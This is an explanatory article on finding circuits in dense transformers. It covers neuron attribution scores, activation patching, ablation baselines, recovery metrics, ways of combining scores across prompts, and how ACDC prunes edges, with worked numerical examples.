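# Finding circuits in dense transformers by scoring neurons and ablating everything outside the mask

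## Circuits, neurons and interventions

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter a trained network's internal values to work out which algorithms it has learned. Most of this work is now on language models, nearly all of which are transformers.

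One common way to find a circuit is to score every neuron for its influence on a behaviour, keep the high scorers as a *mask*, and switch off all the other neurons. If the model still shows the behaviour, the mask is a candidate circuit. The models here are *dense* transformers, the ordinary kind. Their training did not force most weights or activations to zero, so nothing keeps the parts that produce one behaviour separate from the parts that produce another.

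### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

In between, each token position has its own long vector, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back in:

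$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$'s attention block, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector that represents the token. Because these vectors are added together, whatever layer 2 adds is still there at layer 10 unless another layer cancels it.

An attention block consists of several *heads* that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

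An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream vector into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding MLP blocks than attention heads.

### Where the neuron sits

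Most recent language models use a *gated* MLP. With $x$ for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out the normalisation step that comes first, the block computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. This design, SwiGLU, comes from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

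A *neuron* is one coordinate of $h$. It sits after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. (GPT-2 has no gate, but its neurons sit in the same place.) Writing the block out neuron by neuron makes its role plainer:

$$h_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x), \qquad m = \sum_k h_k\, d_k$$

Each neuron compares the stream with two fixed directions, $g_k$ and $u_k$, and adds a multiple of a third fixed direction, $d_k$. Setting $h_k$ to zero removes only the term $h_k d_k$ from the sum. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total.

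The coordinates of $h$ are a natural set of units, unlike those of the MLP output $m$. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse of $R$, the stream's coordinates change but the logits stay the same. The individual coordinates of the stream are therefore not special, and neither are those of $m$, which is one of the terms in the stream's sum. We can't rotate $h$ in the same way, because SiLU acts on each coordinate separately. $\mathrm{SiLU}(Rz)$ generally differs from $R\,\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$, and no adjustment of the neighbouring matrices compensates for the difference. Interpretability researchers say that $h$ has a *privileged basis*.

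A privileged basis encourages features (properties of the input, such as "this noun is plural") to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features almost-orthogonal directions, which works when few features are active at once. In this arrangement, called *superposition*, one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and many researchers concluded that single neurons were poor units for circuits.

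Some of that pessimism may have come from the choice of which activations to treat as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of $m$. When they used $h$ instead, the circuits for a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason.

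### The model as a graph

To define a circuit precisely, researchers represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's units, and an edge is a path by which one unit's output enters a later unit's input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) stress in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the researcher chooses the level of detail. Nodes can be whole *components* (an attention head or an MLP block) or individual neurons, and the same unit at two token positions can count as two nodes. Because the residual stream is a sum, edges also run between layers that aren't adjacent. At the level of detail they chose, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

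A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test whether a subgraph is responsible by running it as if it were a model. They feed in a prompt, overwrite everything outside the subgraph with uninformative values, and read off the logits. A neuron mask is the simplest way to specify a subgraph, since it lists nodes and keeps every connection between them. Other methods select individual edges.

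### The indirect-object task and two ways to score it

The field's standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In the prompt "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Outputting the name that occurs only once gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues generated prompts of this type from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

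Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = \log \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. That percentage slightly overstates the model's performance, because the right name got only 49% of the probability on average and most of the rest went to words that the logit difference ignores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own set of prompts.

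The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes in the whole vocabulary. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the distribution after some intervention, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every token. The two measures can disagree about the same circuit. Leave out a head that pushes down the right answer and the logit difference improves on the full model's, whereas the KL divergence counts the change as an error.

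### Activation patching

To find out which parts of the model matter for a behaviour, researchers transplant activations from one run into another. This is *activation patching*, and it needs a pair of prompts. The *clean* prompt elicits the behaviour. The *corrupted* prompt differs as little as possible but has a different correct answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda swap the repeated name, so that the pair becomes:

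- clean: "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "John and Mary went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The procedure takes three runs. First, run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations. Then run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output. Finally, run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the value saved from the clean run. If the output swings back towards "Mary", that unit carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda normalise the swing:

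$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In a made-up example, the logit difference (always Mary minus John) is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching a head raises it from −3.5 to −1.4, the head's effect is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3.

Patching can also put corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this *noising* and call patching clean activations into the corrupted run *denoising*. They warn that the two aren't symmetric, because denoising shows what is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising shows what the behaviour requires.

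Patching only detects differences between the two prompts. Both prompts above should end with a name, so patching a unit that only signals that a name comes next will have little or no effect. GPT-2's heads also cannot attend to later tokens, so every activation before the second clause is identical in the two runs, and patching any of them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing all the names to find every relevant component.

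The procedure requires one run per unit per prompt pair. This is manageable for 144 heads but slow for half a million neurons, so most neuron-level work estimates the effect with gradient-based scores.

### Three values for ablation

*Ablation* means overwriting an activation in order to remove what it contributes. The definitions differ only in what goes in its place. For a neuron with activation $h_k(x)$ on prompt $x$:

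- *zero ablation* writes 0;
- *mean ablation* writes the average of $h_k$ over a reference dataset;
- *resample ablation* writes $h_k(x')$, the neuron's value on some other prompt $x'$.

Noising is resample ablation with the corrupted prompt as $x'$.

Mean ablation is defined relative to a reference dataset, because the average keeps whatever all the dataset's prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts built from the same templates as the task's prompts, but with three unrelated names in each. The averaged output of a head that outputs a name still carries the information that it is a name, but not which one. The average also loses the information that a name occurred twice, because no name repeats in the reference prompts. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have kept that information.

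### The hand-found circuit, and what it takes to confirm one

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand. They started at the logits and worked backwards with *path patching*, a variant of patching that lets a changed activation reach only chosen later components. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

On the example prompt, the circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Induction Heads produce the same signal using the output of Previous Token Heads, which copy information about the first "John" to the token after it. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this signal to make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the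 output. A few Negative Name Mover Heads make that name less likely, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes.

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks intact in this test. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit's 26 heads therefore depend on MLP computation that nobody had mapped, which limits their use as ground truth for studying neurons.

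The 87% figure is evidence that the circuit is *sufficient*, since it comes from keeping only the circuit, ablating the rest, and checking whether the behaviour survives. Testing whether the circuit is *necessary* means ablating the circuit, keeping the rest, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Neither result implies the other. If units A and B can each produce the right answer alone, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B still produces the answer when A is ablated. If the model needs both units together, A is necessary but not sufficient.

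The first situation occurred in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that don't normally copy the name had started doing so, and Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Testing only for necessity would have excluded the heads that copy the name in the intact model.

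Sufficiency tests have the opposite weakness, because an incomplete circuit can pass them. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads matched the full model's logit difference at least as well as the full 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues exposed its gaps only by removing the same heads from the smaller circuit and the full model, which hurt the full model's performance far less.

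## From attribution scores to a tested mask

A mask over several hundred thousand neurons has to come from a procedure that a computer can run from start to finish. It usually goes like this:

1. Choose a task, and a metric for how well the model does it.
2. Collect prompts and keep the ones the model answers correctly.
3. Score every neuron on every prompt.
4. Combine each neuron's scores across prompts.
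5. Keep the neurons that make the cut. These are the mask.
6. On prompts that played no part in the scoring, ablate every neuron outside the mask and measure how much of the behaviour survives.
7. Repeat the test with random masks of the same size.

Papers differ at nearly every step. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) followed the whole sequence to look for the neurons that three Llama 3 models use for arithmetic. It built on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which found neurons in Llama 3 8B that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180.

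### Prompts and metric

The task has to be narrow enough that the next token alone shows whether the model got it right. Nikankin and colleagues used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with operands and answers small enough for the model to represent each as one token. Arora and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the masks on 40 others.

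Arora and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) instead scored neurons on six tasks by the log-probability of the right answer. The choice of metric affects which neurons can get a high score. For example, *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports a neuron in CodeLlama 7B that promotes both the token for three closing parentheses and the token for four. With the logit difference between those two tokens as the metric, the neuron's effects largely cancel and it scores close to zero. Under log-probability it could still score well, because it raises the right token above most of the vocabulary.

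### Why researchers discard the wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, to reduce noise and ensure the circuit contained only parts responsible for correct answers. Naganna and colleagues did the same. For each operator and prompt format, they kept 200 correctly solved problems, 100 for scoring and 100 for testing (division had fewer distinct answers to draw on). *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a model built to be sparse, applies a stricter filter, using only prompts on which the model assigns the target token a probability of at least 0.80.

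There is also a practical reason, since the final test measures how much of the intact model's performance the mask recovers. If the intact model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, its logit difference is negative, and there is no performance to recover.

Not all studies limit their prompts to those the model answers correctly. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit from each of their 1,000 training prompts per task, although the models' accuracy on those prompts ranged from 57% to 100%, so some of their scores come from runs in which the model failed.

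Filtering for correct answers can considerably narrow the behaviour under study. Llama 3.2 1B solved only 528 (21%) of the 2,520 multiplication problems that Naganna and colleagues wrote in symbols, but 73% when they wrote the same problems as Python code. A mask built from its correct symbolic answers is therefore evidence only about how the model handles the 21% it solved.

It also gives no evidence about why the model gets the other four wrong. Perhaps the neurons in the mask don't support the correct answer on those problems, or perhaps they do but other neurons outweigh them. Rai and colleagues found the second pattern when they tested seven models on closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. Judging by the tokens its output promotes, one attention head in CodeLlama 7B favoured the right number almost 100% of the time, while the full model was right 96% of the time.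 Amplifying the most reliable heads and neurons raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. So the models already had sound mechanisms, but less reliable parts outweighed them. A mask of the neurons that best support correct answers would probably leave those parts out.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how much circuits miss in this way. They tested one hand-made and several automatically discovered circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, mean-ablating everything outside each circuit. The circuits chose the same name as the full model in 97.3–99.5% of the cases the model got right, but in only 11.4–41.7% of the cases it got wrong. These circuits consist of heads and edges, so the figures may not carry over to neuron masks.

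Putting the model's errors back into the discovery data only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues looked for a circuit for hard science questions in Gemma 2 2B, using a set of examples in which 38% were questions the model got wrong. The circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors. On the indirect-object task, they gave errors half of the total weight during discovery. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers.

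Some of the gap exists because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions narrowed or disappeared, but those on the indirect-object task did not. Most of the errors on that task came from computation in heads that the circuit's test had ablated, and the researchers could recover them by adding those heads to the hand-made circuit at particular token positions. Making 63 such additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

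### Scoring a neuron on one prompt

The basic attribution score multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient:

$$s_k(x, x') = \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial h_k}$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $m$ the metric. The gradient is the metric's rate of change with respect to $h_k$, so the product is a first-order estimate of how much the metric would fall if we patched in the corrupted activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so patching it should lower the logit difference by about 0.6.

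The advantage is speed. Two forward passes supply all the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradient for every neuron at once.

With this order of subtraction, a positive score means the neuron's clean activation supports the right answer. The edge-attribution formula in Li and Subramani subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses every sign. Anyone selecting the "top" neurons needs to know which order the code uses.

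Many behaviours don't come with neat pairs of prompts. For these, Arora and colleagues replaced the corrupted activation with zero:

$$s_k(x) = h_k(x)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial h_k}$$

The unpaired score estimates the effect of zero-ablating the neuron. The neuron in the example would get 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. The score needs no second prompt, but Arora and colleagues still used a wrong answer to compute the logit difference.

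The two forms can disagree because the paired score, like patching itself, misses any neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a task about Python code. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name differs between pairs, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. The unpaired score can detect that part, but it also assigns importance to neurons that do the same thing on every prompt and whose only contribution to telling the two answers apart is a constant bias towards one of them.

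Gradient scores only approximate the effect of patching a neuron, so Naganna and colleagues used them to make a shortlist. They took the 2,000 neurons with the highest scores in each layer, patched each one exactly, and kept the best 200. A neuron whose gradient score is far too low can still miss the shortlist, so exact patching won't correct its score.

Their metric, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, is the average of two relative changes in probability:

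$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{p'_{\text{after}}}{p'_{\text{before}}} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}} - 1\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer and $p'$ is the probability of the corrupted prompt's answer, each measured before and after patching. Dividing by a tiny probability can produce a very large number. If patching lowers the right answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.45 and raises the other answer's from 0.001 to 0.1, the second term is 1 and the first is 99. A few such prompts can dominate a neuron's average.

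A reader also has to check how the software defines a neuron. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, the default "MLP neuron" is one coordinate of the residual stream at the MLP block's input and output. Scoring the hidden activations $h_k$ requires a different setting.

### Combining scores across prompts

The simplest rule, used by Arora and colleagues, is to average each neuron's scores and keep the $k$ highest. Neurons can be ranked with or without the signs of their scores. A signed ranking selects neurons that support the right answer. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, averages the scores over 500 pairs and then ranks by absolute value, so that components with a strong negative effect also qualify. Taking absolute values before averaging can give a different ranking. If a neuron helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other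 half, its scores average to zero, but their absolute values have a high average.

Li and Subramani used votes instead of averages. For each prompt $i$, they took the top $K$% of neurons as that prompt's own circuit $C_i$. Their mask contains every neuron that appears in at least a share $P$ of these circuits:

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \right\}$$

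The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the prompts on which neuron $c$ was selected. $P$ is the *consensus threshold*. Li and Subramani tried values of $K$ from 1% to 30% and of $P$ from 50% to 100%.

Here are made-up scores for five neurons on four prompts. The last column counts the prompts on which the neuron has one of the two largest absolute scores.

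| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Mean absolute score | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | 3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The top two neurons by mean score are A and C, while a 50% consensus over each prompt's top two selects A and D.

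C is in the first mask because of a single prompt. It might be important for one kind of prompt, or the gradient might have given a bad estimate on that one. D's scores average exactly zero, but each one is large. In the agreement task, D could be a neuron that always pushes towards plural verbs. Its unpaired score would be positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Such a neuron affects the output on every prompt but doesn't help the model tell singular from plural, so whether it belongs in the mask depends on what the mask is meant to explain.

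B contributes a little on every prompt but never ranks in the top two. If we take each prompt's top three instead, B is included on three of the four prompts and joins A and D in the mask. So a consensus threshold still requires us to choose two cutoffs, one for how many neurons to take from each prompt and one for how many prompts a neuron must be included on to enter the mask.

The size of a consensus mask isn't known in advance either. At $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%, it can hold at most 20% of the neurons, since each neuron in the mask must appear in the circuits of at least half the prompts, and each circuit contains only 10% of the neurons. There is no minimum size, and when Li and Subramani required neurons to appear in every prompt's circuit, the masks were nearly empty.

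In the first of their two stages, Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons by the mean plus one standard deviation, in order to favour effects that were both high and consistent. Subtracting the standard deviation would have favoured consistent neurons, but adding it rewards inconsistency. In the table, their score would put C first with about 1.58 and A second with 0.87. The exact-patching stage ranked by plain averages, so it could correct the order of the shortlist but not change which neurons were on it.

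Each of these rules returns a single mask, even if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that averaging assumes a shared mechanism without testing for one. To show the problem, they mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, and averaged edge scores across the mixture. The resulting circuit worked on both tasks, but it was largely a combination of the edges that each task needed on its own. They instead cluster the prompts by their attribution scores and find a separate circuit for each cluster. If C matters on a quarter of all prompts because the model uses a different mechanism for them, clustering might reveal that, while a 50% consensus rule would drop C.

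### Keeping token positions apart

A neuron has an activation, and therefore a score, at every token. Li and Subramani add these scores to get one score per neuron for each prompt. Positive and negative scores can then cancel. A neuron with +0.8 at the subject and −0.7 at the last token ends up with 0.1, although it has a large effect in both places. Adding scores also favours neurons that have small effects at many tokens. A neuron with 0.05 at each of 20 tokens gets a total of 1.0, which ranks it above a neuron with 0.9 at the one token that matters.

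In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on edge scores for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and taking each edge's largest score instead of its sum changed 17.5%. By comparison, drawing different subsets of the data with the same rule for combining positions changed less than 4%.

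The remedy is to treat the same neuron at two positions as two units, as Arora et al. did. This works when each position plays the same role in every prompt. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. scored neurons only at the last token, where the answer appears, so they didn't need to match positions across prompts.

Because real prompts vary in length, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into spans that play the same role across prompts. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span is "war", and in another prompt it is the two words "Black Plague". They add the scores within each span and average these sums across prompts. To test the circuit, they convert each span back into the prompt's actual tokens. Either a person or a language model can define the spans, and they found that the two methods gave circuits that recovered the studied model's behaviour about equally well. Scores can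 still cancel within a span, but scores at the subject no longer cancel those at the end of the sentence.

### Ablating the rest and computing recovery

Attribution scores are estimates for neurons one at a time. They don't show whether the selected neurons work together when the others are gone, and that is what the ablation test is for. The usual measure is *recovery*, which many papers call faithfulness:

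$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m(\text{mask}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m(\text{intact})$ is the metric for the untouched model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with all candidate neurons ablated, and $m(\text{mask})$ is the metric with only the mask kept. Suppose these are 3.0, 0.2 and 2.3. Ablating all the candidates lowers the metric by 2.8, and keeping the mask restores 2.1 of that, so recovery is 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75.

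Arora and colleagues average each difference over the test prompts before dividing. Averaging per-prompt ratios would be riskier, because the denominator is near zero for any prompt on which ablation has little effect.

Recovery can fall below 0 or above 1. If the mask in the example gave a logit difference of 3.7, recovery would be 3.5 / 2.8 = 1.25. Recovery exceeds 1 when the neurons outside the mask have the net effect of suppressing the right answer, so removing them increases the logit difference. Ranking neurons by signed score makes this more likely, because it leaves out the neurons that suppress the right answer. A value above 1 is a mismatch with the model, just as a value below 1 is. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one set of automatically discovered circuits had a recovery of 1.49 on the indirect-object task but reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors.

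A mask that gave −0.2 in the example would have a recovery of −0.4 / 2.8, or about −0.14. A negative recovery means that keeping the mask's neurons gives a worse result than ablating everything. Rai, Geva and Yao got −0.17 when they tested their arithmetic circuit on the task about objects in boxes.

A recovery near 1 can mislead too, because overshoot on some prompts can offset undershoot on others. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. computed recovery from the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit. That ratio is 1 whenever the model answers correctly and can't go higher if the logits are positive, so their recovery never exceeds 1. But the ratio can stay high when the answer is wrong, so a recovery of 0.95 is compatible with many wrong answers. For example, if the right token has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, even though the wrong token is 2.7 times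 as likely.

The baseline also has to ablate the same candidates as the test if a score of zero is to mean that the mask contributes nothing. In their test on Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues mean-ablated only the late neurons outside the mask, leaving attention heads and all neurons before layer 16 intact. For $m(\varnothing)$, however, they mean-ablated all heads and all neurons, so an empty mask might not score zero. To continue the example, suppose that ablating every late neuron, but nothing else, leaves a logit difference of 1.0. An empty mask would then have a recovery of 0.8 / 2.8 = 0.29.

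Details like these make recovery figures hard to compare between papers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) includes a table of seven earlier studies, and no two of them patched or ablated in the same way.

Some researchers choose a target recovery first and then find a mask size that reaches it. *Induction Meets Biology* uses a binary search to find a circuit size that reaches 85% recovery. The search is guaranteed to find the smallest such size only if recovery never falls as the circuit grows, and adding suppressive parts can lower it. Rai, Geva and Yao describe the usual practice as taking the smallest circuit that reaches a target, generally 80% or more, on the held-out test set. Recovery on that set is then not an independent result, because the researcher chose the size to produce it. The informative result is the size, and an independent measure of recovery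 would need a third set of prompts.

### Random masks of the same size

A mask that keeps 20% of the neurons may recover a fair amount of the behaviour whichever neurons it contains. Researchers measure how much by running the same test on randomly chosen neurons. Naganna and colleagues tested random masks of the same size as theirs, and their selected neurons consistently recovered more. The comparison also addresses the baseline problem above, because the intact heads and early layers help both masks equally.

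A fair random mask should resemble the real one in more than size. Li and Subramani ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit itself. They drew their controls from outside the circuit and matched its number of heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, it would make sense to match the layers too. Otherwise, a mask of late-layer neurons could beat a random one simply because late neurons act more directly on the output.

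One random draw can be unusually good or bad, so it's better to use several. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's attention heads at random with five seeds and plots the mean result with a band of one standard deviation either side. One of the rankings it tested, based on the direction of activation changes, did no better than random over most circuit sizes on four of the six tasks. This would have been hard to see without the band, because patching enough heads destroys the behaviour regardless of the order.

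For very small masks, though, random neurons are a weak baseline. In *Sparse Transformer*, ablating 11 random neurons preserved 99.8% of the target token's probability. Almost any ranking that includes a few relevant neurons would beat that. A harder test is to compare the mask with one of the same size from another scoring method.

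## How ACDC and edge attribution patching work

Researchers who propose a new way to find circuits usually compare it with two older methods, ACDC and edge attribution patching. Both select edges between whole components instead of neurons. They differ most in how much computation they need. ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, while edge attribution patching scores all the edges from three passes through the model.

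### Removing a single edge

Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, we can change one term and leave the others alone. To remove the edge from $w$ to $v$, take $w$'s output out of $v$'s input and put in the output that $w$ produced on the corrupted prompt:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{w\,\in\,\text{kept}} w_{\text{now}} \;+ \sum_{w\,\in\,\text{removed}} w_{\text{corr}}$$

Here $w_{\text{now}}$ is $w$'s output in the current run, and $w_{\text{corr}}$ is its output when the intact model runs on the corrupted prompt. Only $v$ receives the substituted output, whereas patching $w$ itself would change the input of every component that receives its output.

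### ACDC, one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues wrote ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the intact model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start with a subgraph $H$ that contains all the edges, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
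3. At each node, remove one incoming edge, run the clean prompts, and measure the average KL divergence from the full model $G$.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

With $H_{\text{new}}$ for the subgraph without the edge, the rule for deletion is

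$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Take a made-up model with two attention heads, A and B, and an MLP block M. M reads from both heads, and the output reads from M and B. (A real transformer would have more edges.) With $\tau$ = 0.10, a run might go like this:

| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
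| M → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| B → output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | delete |
| B → M | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | delete |
| A → M | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.74 | keep |

The circuit is A → M → output. B has lost both of its outgoing edges, so nothing it computes can reach the output. Working backwards from the output helps because, if B had incoming edges, ACDC would delete them all, since removing them could no longer change the divergence.

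The final divergence is 0.11, which is above the threshold. This is possible because $\tau$ limits the rise from each deletion, not the total. In a graph with thousands of edges, many small rises can add up.

### What ACDC costs

ACDC tests each edge with a forward pass over all the prompts, so GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 edges, can require about 32,000 passes. Conmy and colleagues got a run on the indirect-object task down to 8 minutes by using 50 prompts and a coarser graph, but some of their larger runs took several hours. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took more than five hours on an H100 GPU with 200 prompts from more varied templates, and more than eleven hours with 400.

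The number of passes ACDC needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. This rules out ACDC for neurons in any large model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on individual neurons only in tiny transformers that they had compiled from short programs.

### Where ACDC goes wrong

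ACDC is a greedy algorithm: it takes each decision on the evidence available at that moment and never goes back. This causes trouble when two edges do the same job. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer to show the problem. Two heads, with outputs $x$ and $y$, feed an MLP that computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, the result is 1 when either of them is 1, so the MLP acts as an OR gate. On the test prompt both are 1, and removing an edge sets its value to 0. Removing $x$ leaves the result at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Removing $y$ as well would change the result to 0, so ACDC keeps $y$. The circuit it returns has only one of the two heads, although both are inputs to the gate.

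Which head ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests edges. By default, it tests edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and within a layer it goes from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On a task about repeated sequences in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going from the lowest-numbered head to the highest within each layer. Renumbering the heads would not change the model's behaviour, so a circuit that depends on the numbering is partly arbitrary.

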